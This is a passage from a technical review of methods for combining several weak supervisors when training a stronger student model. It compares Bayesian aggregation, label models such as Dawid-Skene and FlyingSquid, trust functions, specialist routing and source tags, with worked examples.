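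The division is rough because the token scores in the 2024 version add up to the word's score, but the probabilities of successive tokens should multiply. If a supervisor gives a word a probability of 0.8 and the student splits it into two equally likely tokens, each token gets a target of 0.4. Multiplied together, these targets imply a probability of only 0.16 for the word.

Soft labels still made a bigger difference than the choice between averaging and the Bayesian loss. With hard labels, the five-supervisor Bayesian student scored 65.6, below the best supervisor. It scored 70.4 with the supervisors' probabilities for the target tokens, and 72.1 when the student's own predictions filled in the rest. So part of the final gain comes from training the student partly on its own predictions, which the confidence loss also does.

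#### Joint decoding fails with five

With three supervisors, joint decoding was competitive. With five, its student scored 67.1 with plain training and 67.5 with the confidence loss, below the best supervisor in both cases. Cui and colleagues traced the problem to TinyLlama with some further tests, all with plain training:

| Supervisors | Student |
|---|---|
| First three | 70.3 ± 0.3 |
| First three and BLOOM | 71.1 ± 0.8 |
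| All five, but TinyLlama only proposes answers | 70.6 ± 0.9 |
| All five, proposing and scoring | 67.1 ± 1.0 |

TinyLlama did most of its damage through its scores rather than its answers. A larger pool of answers gives a poor scorer more bad ones to choose from. When each supervisor proposed ten answers instead of five, the student trained by all five supervisors fell further, to 65.0, while the student trained by the first three did not change.

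Cui and colleagues say that TinyLlama performs poorly on this task, but its own score was the second highest of the five. A model can evidently write good answers and still be bad at ranking those of others. More surprisingly, one scorer could outweigh the other four. If the scores are log-probabilities, this may be because they aren't on a common scale. Suppose four supervisors with a combined weight of 0.9 each score the right answer 1 unit higher than a wrong one, and the fifth, with a weight of 0.1, scores the wrong answer 10 units higher. The wrong answer wins, by 1.0 to 0.9. Converting each supervisor's scores to ranks before combining them would prevent this.

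#### Where the weights came from

For slot filling, Cui and colleagues gave the supervisors unequal weights. They describe these as fixed values based on the models' performance, but the weights do not follow the supervisors' own scores.

| | GPT-2 Large | OPT-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | BLOOM-1B1 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Supervisor's own score | 66.0 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 65.1 | 67.6 |
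| PGR of its student, with confidence loss | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.34 | −0.25 |

BLOOM, the least accurate supervisor, is tied for the highest weight, and TinyLlama, the second most accurate, is tied for the lowest. The weights instead follow the order of the last row, the PGR of the student trained on each supervisor's labels alone. This may be a coincidence, but if the weights were based on these results, choosing them required true labels, possibly those of the test set, and a separate training run for each supervisor.

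Equal weights worked about as well as hand-set ones, giving the Bayesian student a score of 71.5 ± 1.9 compared with 72.1 ± 1.3. Weighting each supervisor by its confidence in the particular answer did clearly worse, at 68.7. Cui and colleagues suggest that the soft labels already contain this information, so using it again as a weight is redundant. Redundancy would explain a lack of improvement, but it is a weaker explanation for a score 3.4 points below that of the hand-set weights. Another possibility is that the supervisors are often confident when they are wrong.

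#### A final round of preference training

Cui and colleagues then trained the best slot-filling student with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write a preferred answer and less likely to write a rejected one. The student wrote several answers to each command, and the five supervisors scored them as in joint decoding. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Because weak supervisors will sometimes rank the two in the wrong order, the researchers used a conservative variant of DPO that assumes each pair has a 10% chance of being reversed.

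| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 70.6 | 73.0 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| After preference training | 70.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

All three students improved, by 0.1 to 0.5 points, which is small compared with the 2.4 points between the best and worst seeds before this step. Average PGR, measured against the best supervisor, rose from 0.60 to 0.65. The scoring that failed in joint decoding was at least good enough to separate the student's best answers from its worst.

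### An independent test of the Bayesian method

Jeon and colleagues included the Bayesian method among the baselines for their own method, using three supervisors with equal weights. In all seven text classification comparisons, the Bayesian student was less accurate than both its supervisors and a student trained on their averaged labels. When three models with 1 billion parameters labelled product reviews of the kind they had trained on, their mean accuracy was 69.7%, the student trained on averaged labels scored 70.3% and the Bayesian student scored 66.3%. In the worst case, with a 14-billion-parameter student and unfamiliar reviews, the Bayesian student scored 59.1%, 11.4 points below the student trained on averaged labels.

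These failures don't necessarily contradict the SciQ results. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own implementation, based on earlier code for evidential deep learning, and losses this large look more like a training problem than a weakness of the labels. The regulariser is hard to tune, particularly with many classes. Cui and colleagues themselves had to scale it down for slot filling, where every token in the vocabulary is a class. But if a method needs careful tuning to avoid performing worse than its supervisors, that is a serious drawback for anyone without true labels to tune it with.

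Jeon and colleagues also tried more varied supervisors on three image datasets. When the supervisors differed only in their random seed, as in the text experiments, the Bayesian method averaged 47.8% and plain averaging 49.7%. The Bayesian method did better with three different architectures (44.2% vs. 43.4%) and with supervisors trained on different parts of the data (50.1% vs. 49.4%). These leads are small, but they fit the SciQ results better, since the SciQ supervisors also came from different families.

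## Estimating each supervisor's reliability without true labels

Giving better supervisors more weight requires knowing which ones are better, but weak-to-strong training has no true labels to check them against. Cui and colleagues set their slot-filling weights by hand. A label model instead estimates each supervisor's reliability from how often the supervisors agree. If two supervisors usually agree and a third often disagrees with both, the third is probably making more mistakes.

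### Dawid and Skene's method

The idea comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate the error rates in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. The problem is circular. With the true labels, we could count each labeller's errors, and with the error rates, we could work out the most likely true labels. Their method alternates between the two:

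1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate how often each labeller gives each answer for each true class.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each class for every example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If labeller $j$ gave example $i$ the label $\ell_{ij}$, then

$$P(\text{example } i \text{ is class } k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\ell_{ij}}.$$

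Here $\pi_k$ is the share of examples in class $k$, and $C^{(j)}_{k,\ell}$ is how often labeller $j$ assigns label $\ell$ to examples whose true class is $k$. Multiplying the rates is correct only if the labellers' errors are independent within each class.

Suppose labellers A, B and C answer 100 yes-or-no questions. All three agree on 60. A disagrees with the other two on 8, B on 12 and C on 20. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that the two answers are equally common and that each labeller is equally accurate on both.

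| Estimated accuracy (%) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote taken as true | 92.0 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| After one round | 91.5 | 86.3 | 76.8 |
| After two rounds | 91.7 | 85.9 | 76.1 |
| Final | 92.8 | 85.0 | 75.7 |

The majority vote counts a supervisor as wrong whenever it disagrees with the other two. After the first estimate, A has a 28% chance of being right in such cases, and C has only 5%. A is therefore credited with being right in some of its disagreements, which mostly lowers the reliability estimates for B and C.

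The method needs at least three labellers, because the agreement between two can't show which is better. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two language models, but started the estimation from 400 human annotations. The method also needs an assumption about whether the labellers are mostly right or mostly wrong, since labellers who are each wrong 80% of the time agree as often as labellers who are each right 80% of the time. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses the method on panels of AI judges, picks whichever of the two possibilities agrees with the majority vote.

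### The three-labeller formula

FlyingSquid, the label model that Cui and colleagues compared with their own method, uses a formula instead of repeated guessing. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Fast and Three-rious* for cheap labelling sources such as hand-written rules. For example, to find television interviews with Bernie Sanders, one source might recognise his face and another might search the captions for his name.

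Write the two answers as $+1$ and $-1$. Let $Y$ be the true label and $\lambda_i$ the label from supervisor $i$. The product $\lambda_i Y$ is $+1$ when the supervisor is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so for a supervisor with accuracy $p_i$ its average is

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i Y] = p_i - (1-p_i) = 2p_i - 1.$$

This is the supervisor's reliability, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels. Since $Y^2 = 1$, the product of two supervisors' labels is $\lambda_i\lambda_j = (\lambda_i Y)(\lambda_j Y)$. If their errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

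$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i\lambda_j] = a_i a_j.$$

We can measure the left side without true labels, because it is the share of examples on which the two supervisors agree minus the share on which they disagree. Three supervisors give three such equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the two that contain $a_1$ and dividing by the third gives

$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}}.$$

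In the example with A, B and C, the pairs agree on 80, 72 and 68 of the 100 questions, so the averages are 0.60, 0.44 and 0.36. The formula gives A a reliability of 0.856 and an accuracy of 92.8%, the same result that the repeated guessing reached.

The first three supervisors of Cui and colleagues had accuracies of 0.717, 0.699 and 0.685 on SciQ, or reliabilities of 0.434, 0.398 and 0.370. If their errors were independent, the averages for the three pairs would be 0.1727, 0.1606 and 0.1473, meaning that the pairs would agree on 57% to 59% of the examples. The formula then recovers the first supervisor's reliability:

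$$\sqrt{0.1727 \times 0.1606 \,/\, 0.1473} = 0.434.$$

Even if these supervisors' errors were independent, the estimate would be noisy. With the 5,000 examples they labelled for the student, the standard error of the first supervisor's estimated accuracy would be about 1.5 percentage points, roughly the difference in accuracy between one supervisor and the next.

With more than three supervisors, FlyingSquid applies the formula to every valid group of three and takes the mean or median. When Fu and colleagues used randomly chosen groups instead, performance fell by 23.8 points on average. The formula's square root doesn't determine the sign of the estimate, so they assume the supervisors are better than chance on average.

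### When supervisors share errors

The SciQ supervisors agreed on about 75% of the examples, not 57% to 59%. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the supervisors complement each other well, but it is far too much agreement for the formula.

If every pair agrees exactly 75% of the time, each average is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, and the formula gives every supervisor the same reliability:

$$a = \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \,/\, 0.5} = 0.707.$$

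The estimated accuracy is 0.85, although the true accuracies are near 0.70. The formula can't distinguish supervisors that agree because they are right from supervisors that agree because they make the same mistakes. It also gives the supervisors equal weights, so the label model becomes a plain vote.

This may explain why FlyingSquid's students scored within 0.7 points of those trained by plain averaging on SciQ. The real pairs did not all agree at the same rate, so the weights were probably not identical, but better weights could hardly have helped. If the five supervisors' errors were independent, the ideal log-odds weights, calculated from their true accuracies, would range from 0.78 to 1.00. Any three supervisors would then outweigh the other two, so the weighted vote would give the same hard labels as a majority vote.

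Shared errors also make the soft labels overconfident. Three supervisors with an accuracy of 0.85 and independent errors would be right 99.5% of the time when unanimous, so FlyingSquid would give a unanimous label about that probability. But the real supervisors, with an average accuracy of 70% and 75% agreement, must have been wrong on at least 8% of the examples where all three agreed.

The formula does more harm when only some of the supervisors share errors. Suppose two supervisors are near-copies of each other, each right 70% of the time and agreeing on 95% of the examples, while a third is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors. The formula estimates the copies' accuracy at 97% and the third supervisor's at 63%. The weighted vote then follows the copies whenever they agree, so it is right only 71.5% of the time.

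A shared tendency to answer "yes" has a similar effect. If three supervisors with otherwise independent errors are right on 90% of the examples where the answer is "yes" and 50% of those where it is "no", the formula gives an accuracy of 78% when the true figure is 70%. The method of Dawid and Skene handles this case because it estimates separate error rates for each class, as does a more complicated version of the formula that Fu and colleagues describe. Neither method corrects for supervisors that fail on the same questions.

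FlyingSquid lets the user specify which sources have related errors, and uses only groups of three in which no two sources are marked as related. This doesn't help if all the supervisors' errors are related, as those of language models trained on similar text may well be. Fu and colleagues offer a fallback that divides a source's average label by the average true label, but they warn that it is inaccurate when the average true label is close to zero. That average is exactly zero when a dataset has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, as most datasets in weak-to-strong experiments do. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) mentions a newer label model, CARE, that estimates the bias and correlation of AI judges without true labels.

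FlyingSquid was much more useful on the tasks it was designed for. When Fu and colleagues trained models to find mentions of married couples in news articles, the F1 score was 19.3 with labels from a majority vote of nine sources and 49.6 with labels from FlyingSquid. Those sources could abstain when they had no basis for a label, and replacing abstentions with random votes lowered scores by an average of 25.6 points across the tasks. The language-model supervisors answered every question, so FlyingSquid couldn't benefit from abstentions.

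### Trust functions

Another approach is to learn what a supervisor's mistakes look like on a different dataset, where true labels are plentiful. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, did this for one supervisor at a time. They score each weak label separately and train the student only on the labels with the highest scores:

1. The supervisor answers questions from a labelled dataset, and the experimenters mark each answer right or wrong.
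2. They record the supervisor's hidden state, the list of numbers in its last layer, at the final token of each answer.
3. They train a small neural network to predict from these numbers whether the answer was right. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the trust score.
4. The supervisor labels new questions, the network scores the labels, and the student trains on the most trusted ones.

The network measures trust much better from the end of the answer than from the end of the question. In a test on chess puzzles, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.96 for the answer and 0.74 for the question. The AUC is the probability that a right label scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

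For general knowledge, the network learned from the MMLU exam questions and scored labels on five other multiple-choice datasets. For mathematics, it learned from one set of problems and scored labels on a harder set. For chess, both sets of puzzles came from the same source. The table shows accuracies in per cent. Students in the same row trained on the same number of examples.

| Task, supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student, untrained | Student, unfiltered labels | Student, trusted labels | Student, true labels |
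|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Trusted labels beat unfiltered ones in every row, and in four of the five rows they came within a point of true labels or surpassed them. In the last row, the student did better than with true labels mainly because the network chose more useful puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but gave the student their true labels, it scored 43.6%. In chess, even unfiltered labels from a supervisor that solves 7% of the puzzles worked almost as well as true labels. The untrained models often failed to write a valid move, so a large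 part of what they learned may have been the format.

The knowledge results have a more serious problem, because the network had probably seen the ARC and OpenBookQA questions before. With the Qwen supervisor, the AUC was between 0.997 and 1.000 on the two ARC datasets and OpenBookQA, but only 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. A perfect AUC on OpenBookQA is hard to believe for a supervisor that gets 39% of the test questions right. The network learned from about 100,000 MMLU training questions. MMLU itself has only about 16,000 questions, but the larger training set that comes with it includes questions from other benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA.

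SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore the fairer test. Averaged over the eight students, trusted labels beat unfiltered labels by 1.1 points on SciQ and 1.5 on SocialIQA. True labels beat unfiltered labels by 1.2 and 1.5 points, so the filter still recovered nearly all of the possible gain. A simpler method came close, gaining 0.6 and 1.4 points by keeping the labels in which the supervisor was most confident after seeing five worked examples.

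The labelled data also has to resemble the new task. A network that learned from chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. Choosing how many labels to keep is also difficult. In the knowledge experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many labels as the supervisor got right, up to 2,000, which requires true labels to count. They also tested a more practical rule on chess, using 3,000 puzzles with true labels to find a cut-off that would leave at most 10% wrong labels. It kept 16% of the puzzles, and under 10% of their labels were wrong. But the statistical guarantee applies only to a cut-off chosen in advance, and no cut-off qualified after they corrected for trying thousands.

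#### Trust scores for several supervisors

Trust functions would need a separate network for each supervisor, because the numbers in one model's hidden state don't mean the same thing in another's. Each network would need labelled data, though all of them could learn from the same questions. The scores would also have to be comparable, so that 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right for every supervisor.

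The experimenter could then weight each vote by the log-odds of its trust score. Suppose one supervisor answers "yes" with a trust score of 0.9 and two answer "no" with scores of 0.6. The weights are 2.20 for "yes" and 0.81 in total for "no", so the combined label is "yes". Unlike a fixed weight, this would let a generally weak supervisor determine the label on the examples it handles best. However, adding the log-odds again assumes that the supervisors' errors are independent. Training a single network on all the supervisors' hidden states could avoid this assumption, because the network could learn from the true labels which mistakes the supervisors share.

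Uzunoğlu and colleagues list pipelines with several supervisors as future work. Their experiments use a second supervisor only in a baseline without trust scores, which keeps the labels on which the two supervisors agree. On the knowledge tasks, training on these labels beat training on unfiltered labels for five of the eight students, but did worse by 0.9 to 1.3 points for the three largest Qwen students.

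## Co-supervised learning: routing each example to a specialist

The methods so far assume that every supervisor can attempt every example. Suppose instead that each of eight supervisors knows a different 125 of 1,000 kinds of object. For any photograph, seven of them have never learned the right answer, so a vote is nearly useless and the problem is to find the eighth. Liu and Alahi's *Co-Supervised Learning* does this using the student's own predictions.

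Liu and Alahi's method adapts the hierarchical mixture of experts, a design from the early 1990s. *Bayesian Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts* (2012) describes it as a tree of switches, called gating nodes, that selects one of several expert models for each input. Much like Dawid and Skene's method, the original training procedure alternates between estimating which expert is responsible for each example and refitting the experts and gating nodes. That procedure uses true labels, which Liu and Alahi replace with the student's predictions. They also leave the experts fixed, as human specialists largely would be.

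### The loop

The supervisors are one generalist, which covers the whole problem, and several levels of increasingly narrow specialists.

1. Train the student on the generalist's labels.
2. Have the student predict a label, $\hat y$, for each training example.
3. Have all the specialists at the next level label the same examples. For each example, choose the specialist that agrees best with the student's prediction.
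4. Discard labels that look unreliable.
5. Train the student on the remaining labels from the chosen specialists.
6. Repeat from step 2 with narrower specialists.

The rule in step 3 is

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \; p(z \mid x)\; p(\hat y \mid x, z).$$

The first factor is the probability that example $x$ belongs to specialist $z$'s field. A separate classifier can estimate it, or the experimenter can treat all fields as equally likely. The second factor is the probability that the specialist assigns to the student's prediction.

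Suppose the picture is a pencil sketch of a violin, and the student wrongly predicts "cello". One specialist trained on sketches and the other on photographs:

| | Violin | Cello | Guitar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch specialist | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Photograph specialist | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

If both fields are equally likely, the sketch specialist wins by 0.30 to 0.10. It labels the example "violin", so the student's wrong guess has led to the right answer. Liu and Alahi rely on cases like this, in which the student can identify an example's field but not its exact answer.

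The rule can also choose the wrong specialist. If the photograph specialist had given "cello" a probability of 0.60, it would have won, and its label would have confirmed the student's mistake. A classifier that gave "sketch" a probability of 0.90 would have prevented this, because the sketch specialist would then have won by 0.27 to 0.06.

When the specialists divide up the classes instead of the styles, the rule becomes simpler. It picks the specialist that covers the class the student predicted, since a specialist trained only on animals should give "cello" almost no probability. The student's prediction then only needs to fall in the right group of classes. If it falls in the wrong group, the label is certain to be wrong too, because the chosen specialist doesn't cover the correct class.

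### Two consistency filters

Even the right specialist mislabels some examples. A common remedy is to drop the labels that conflict most with the model's predictions, but this requires knowing roughly what share of the labels is wrong. Liu and Alahi report that earlier methods for estimating that share were far off in weak-to-strong training, because they assume independence between models or between examples.

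They instead train an extra student for each specialist, called a local student, and apply two tests. Teacher-student consistency requires the specialist's label to agree with the local student's prediction. Local-global consistency requires the local student's prediction to agree with the main student's. For specialist $m$ at level $k$, this means

$$d(\hat y_{km}, \tilde y_{km}) < \bar\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad d(\hat y_k, \hat y_{km}) < \bar\epsilon,$$

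where $\tilde y_{km}$ is the specialist's label, $\hat y_{km}$ the local student's prediction and $\hat y_k$ the main student's, while $d$ measures how far two of them differ.

The experiments use top-3 class agreement as the threshold $\bar\epsilon$. Liu and Alahi don't explain this, but it presumably means that one model's label must be among the other's three most likely classes. In the violin example, the label "violin" passes if the local student also predicts "violin" and the main student's top three are "cello", "violin" and "harp". A label of "tennis racket" fails if it isn't among the local student's top three. With 1,000 classes, this test is lenient and removes only clear conflicts.

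### Results on images

Liu and Alahi wanted to improve training when the supervisor is much weaker than the student. They trained one image classifier for different lengths of time to make supervisors of varying accuracy, and PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. For the main experiments, they kept the supervisors weak by training them for only one pass through the data.

The supervisors use image features from AlexNet, a 2012 network, and the student uses features from the much stronger DINOv2 ViT-B/14. For both, training changes only a single linear layer on top of these features. The supervisors learn from the true labels in each dataset's training set, and the student learns from weak labels on part of the validation set.

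| | ImageNet | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of specialists | 2, 4 or 8 | 2 or 6 |
| What divides them | Object class (500, 250 or 125 each) | Style of image, such as sketches or paintings |
| Images for training the student | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Images for testing | 10,000 | 20,000 |

On ImageNet, Liu and Alahi measured how accurate the specialists' labels would be with perfect routing, which uses the true label to choose the specialist. Each doubling of the number of specialists added over 5 percentage points, so labels from eight specialists were more than 15 points more accurate than the generalist's. Routing by the student's predictions achieved about two thirds of this gain, and accuracy was still rising at eight specialists.

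Some of the gain comes from the routing itself. Knowing which group of 125 classes, out of 1,000, contains the answer makes the question easier for any supervisor and raises the accuracy of random guessing from 0.1% to 0.8%. The generalist would probably also improve if it could choose only among the classes in the group the student picked. Liu and Alahi did not test this, so it is unclear how much the specialists' narrower training adds.

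More accurate labels also produced better students. On ImageNet, a student taught by eight specialists with both filters had a PGR more than 15% higher than a student taught by the generalist, for both hard and soft labels. On DomainNet, with six specialists, the student's PGR was 17% higher for hard labels and 14% higher for soft ones. These figures are averages over three random seeds.

The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because Liu and Alahi do not say whether the percentages are percentage points or relative increases, or which supervisor's accuracy they used as the baseline for the specialists' student. Suppose the generalist is 30% accurate, the specialists' routed labels are 40% accurate, and the ceiling is 74%. The generalist's student scores 50%, and the specialists' student scores 57%. With the generalist as the baseline for both students, PGR rises from 0.45 to 0.61,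 an increase of 16 points or 35%. With the routed labels as the baseline for the specialists' student, its PGR is 0.50, an increase of only 5 points or 10%.

On any of these readings, the specialists' student was more accurate than the generalist's student. This is a demanding comparison because the generalist was almost certainly the best single supervisor. A specialist that knows 125 classes can't score more than about 12.5% on all of ImageNet. But some of the gain may have come from the filters, which improved the student in every setting that Liu and Alahi tested. On DomainNet, going from two specialists to six helped much more with filtering than without it.

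These specialists differ in subject but not in overall strength. They all use the same AlexNet features, and on ImageNet, specialists at the same level cover equal numbers of classes. The routing rule measures a supervisor's agreement with the student, not its reliability, so it isn't designed for supervisors of different strengths. If the student predicts "cello", the rule selects a supervisor that gives "cello" a probability of 0.6 over one that gives it 0.3, even if the first is usually 60% accurate and the second 80%. A label model is designed to estimate which of the two is right more often.

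### The risk of self-confirmation

A student that chooses its own teachers may choose the ones that share its mistakes. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes a similar problem, known as confirmation bias, in which networks that train on their own predictions overfit to the wrong ones. One remedy in that setting is to include some true labels in every training batch, but weak-to-strong training has no true labels.

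The rise in label accuracy does not answer the objection, because if the chosen specialists merely repeated the student's predictions, the labels would be exactly as accurate as the student, which may already be more accurate than the generalist. The student's improvement after training on the specialists' labels is better evidence. The student would be unlikely to improve much if the specialists only repeated its predictions, although the confidence loss shows that training partly on a model's own predictions can sometimes help.

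Liu and Alahi's main safeguard is filtering, but the filters detect disagreement, so they miss mistakes that the models share. In the bad version of the violin example, the student and the photograph specialist both predict "cello". The local student learned from that specialist, so it will probably predict "cello" too, and the wrong label passes both tests. If the sketch specialist correctly predicts "violin", however, its label could be rejected because "violin" isn't among the main student's top three predictions. The filters helped on balance, so they must have removed more harmful labels than useful ones, but this doesn't show that they prevented self-confirmation.

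Liu and Alahi do not report how often the student received the right label for images it had initially got wrong.

Shared mistakes may also be especially harmful, because the mistakes a student already makes should be among the easiest for it to learn. Burns and colleagues made several sets of artificial labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error, and the students' results varied widely. Students quickly overfitted when the errors followed an easy pattern, such as wrong labels on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

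### Eight skills in one language model

Liu and Alahi tested only image classification and say it is unclear how well their findings apply to language models. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, come closest to testing this. They used Qwen1.5 models and eight datasets, each representing a different skill, including mathematics, planning, fact-checking and reasoning about time. For each skill, they fine-tuned a weak model on true labels and had it label new questions. They then trained one student on the labels for all eight skills.

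This student did about as well on average as separate students that each learned one skill. The skills also hardly affected one another. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the mathematics labels with worse ones from a smaller model, the student's other skills stayed about the same, and removing the mathematics data didn't hurt them either.

So several narrow supervisors can teach one language model without interfering with each other, but there is little evidence that they help each other. The experiment doesn't test routing, because the dataset already determines which supervisor labels each question. The supervisors in each run were usually the same size, so they too differed in subject rather than strength.

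Zhou and colleagues also tested self-training, which is relevant to the objection to co-supervised learning. They had the trained student relabel the questions and trained a second student on the new labels. The second student was less accurate than the first. A mixture of the new labels and the weak labels worked better than the new labels alone but worse than the weak labels alone. If the same is true for images, a routing rule that only returned the student's own answers would have made Liu and Alahi's students worse. Their students improved, which suggests that the specialists corrected some of the students' mistakes.

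Self-training can work with careful selection, though. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each mathematics question ten times, and trained the student only on questions where enough of the answers agreed. They then had that student answer the discarded questions and added its most consistent answers to the training data. Across two model families and two datasets, adding these answers at the best thresholds raised the number of test questions answered correctly by 3 to 24, out of 500 or 1,319 depending on the dataset.

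In the same experiment, a stricter threshold always made the labels more accurate, but beyond a certain point it made the student worse. The average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Consistency filters for images could have the same drawback, since they are most likely to discard hard images, where a specialist's knowledge may be most useful. The lenient top-3 threshold probably limits this problem.

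When the student and the weak supervisor disagreed, Zhou and colleagues treated the student's answer as suspect, the opposite of Liu and Alahi's approach. They trained a classifier to distinguish answers on which the two agreed from the student's answers when they disagreed, then used it to select weak labels. The selected labels were more accurate, and among disagreements the classifier kept a relatively large share of the cases where the supervisor was right and the student wrong. The student trained first on all the weak labels and then on the selected ones. With the smallest supervisor, which had 0.5 billion parameters, this raised PGR from about 0.3 to about 0.5. The gain was smaller with larger supervisors, which made fewer mistakes.

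### Routing among stronger language specialists

More direct tests of routing come from a method developers use to combine several specialist language models into one. The student writes an answer, and a specialist scores each token by how likely the specialist would have been to write it. The specialists are usually at least as large as the student, so this isn't weak-to-strong training, but the developer still has to choose which specialist teaches each example.

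*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several answers to this question, using specialists in mathematics, coding and following instructions, all the same size as the student. The figures are average percentage scores on six benchmarks for Qwen3.5 models of three sizes.

| Source of the feedback | 9B | 4B | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist for every question | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
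| Average of the three specialists | 58.0 | 49.6 | 26.9 |
| Specialist chosen from the student's response | 58.1 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Specialist chosen by the question's subject | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| Chosen by subject, with rescaled feedback | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |

Choosing the specialist based on the student's response worked no better overall than choosing it by the question's known subject. Neither method produced a better student than learning everything from the best single specialist. Li and colleagues attributed this mainly to differences in the strength of the specialists' feedback. For the 4-billion-parameter student, the instruction-following specialist initially supplied 94% of the combined training signal. Rescaling the feedback for each subject made the students slightly better than those taught by the best single specialist, though some of these differences could be due to chance.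 Sending each question to the right specialist is therefore not always enough. Class labels don't vary in scale like this, so the problem is probably milder in Liu and Alahi's experiments.

Routing can work better when it is based on something other than the subject or agreement with the student. *MOPD-Router* (2026) chooses specialists separately for each token. It compares each specialist with the general model from which all the specialists started, and uses a specialist only if its correction to the student points in the same direction as what it learned in its specialist training. This rule scored 3.95 points higher than routing by subject, without needing to know the subject. Giving more weight to confident specialists barely improved on a plain average when the data had no subject labels. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026) selects specialists by checking whether their answers are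 correct, but this requires knowing the correct answers, which weak-to-strong training does not provide.

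## Telling the student which supervisor gave each label

With source tags, the experimenter marks each training input with the name of the supervisor that labelled it, for instance by writing "labeller: small model" above the question. The student learns to predict the label each supervisor would give, and the experimenter picks a tag when asking it new questions. The experimenter can therefore choose which supervisor to trust after training, whereas routing requires that choice for each example before the student trains on it.

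The idea is older than weak-to-strong training. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) proposed it for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A recording of mediocre behaviour accurately shows how to behave at that level, so a model can safely learn from it if the recording is labelled with its quality. Researchers who study disagreement between human annotators also tell the model who gave each label. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) gives each annotator a learned vector, and *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) gives each one a special token.

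No published weak-to-strong experiment seems to have tagged labels with the identity or size of the weak model that gave them. The case for source tags therefore rests on theory and on related work, much of it about chess, where ratings measure each player's strength.

### What a perfect student would learn

Suppose the student has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. On question $x$, supervisor $i$ gives the answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$, and it supplies a share $w_i$ of the labels. Without tags, the training loss is lowest when the student predicts the mixture of the supervisors:

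$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(y \mid x).$$

If the student samples its answers from this mixture, its expected accuracy is the average of the supervisors' accuracies, weighted by their shares. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the shares are equal, such a student can't beat its best supervisor. To beat it, the student has to favour its most likely answers more strongly than the mixture does. If it always gives its most likely answer, that answer is the winner of a vote among the supervisors, weighted by the number of labels each supplied.

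With tags, the loss is lowest when the student predicts $f_i(y \mid x)$ under tag $i$, so it copies each supervisor separately. Suppose three supervisors answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% and make independent errors. Weaker supervisors take less compute, so the three label 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions respectively.

| How the perfect student answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
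| No tags, sampled answer | 65.7% |
| No tags, most likely answer | 60.0% |
| Strongest supervisor's tag | 80.0% |
| Equal average over the three tags | 78.8% |

The weakest supervisor provides four sevenths of the labels, so without tags the student's most likely answer is always the weakest supervisor's, even when the other two agree on a different one. Using the strongest supervisor's tag avoids this. Averaging the student's predictions over the tags gives the ordinary majority vote, and the experimenter can change the weights in that average without retraining. If all three supervisors had labelled every question, the untagged student would also have reached 78.8%, and the strongest supervisor's tag would have added only 1.2 points. Tags should therefore help most when weak supervisors supply most of the labels.

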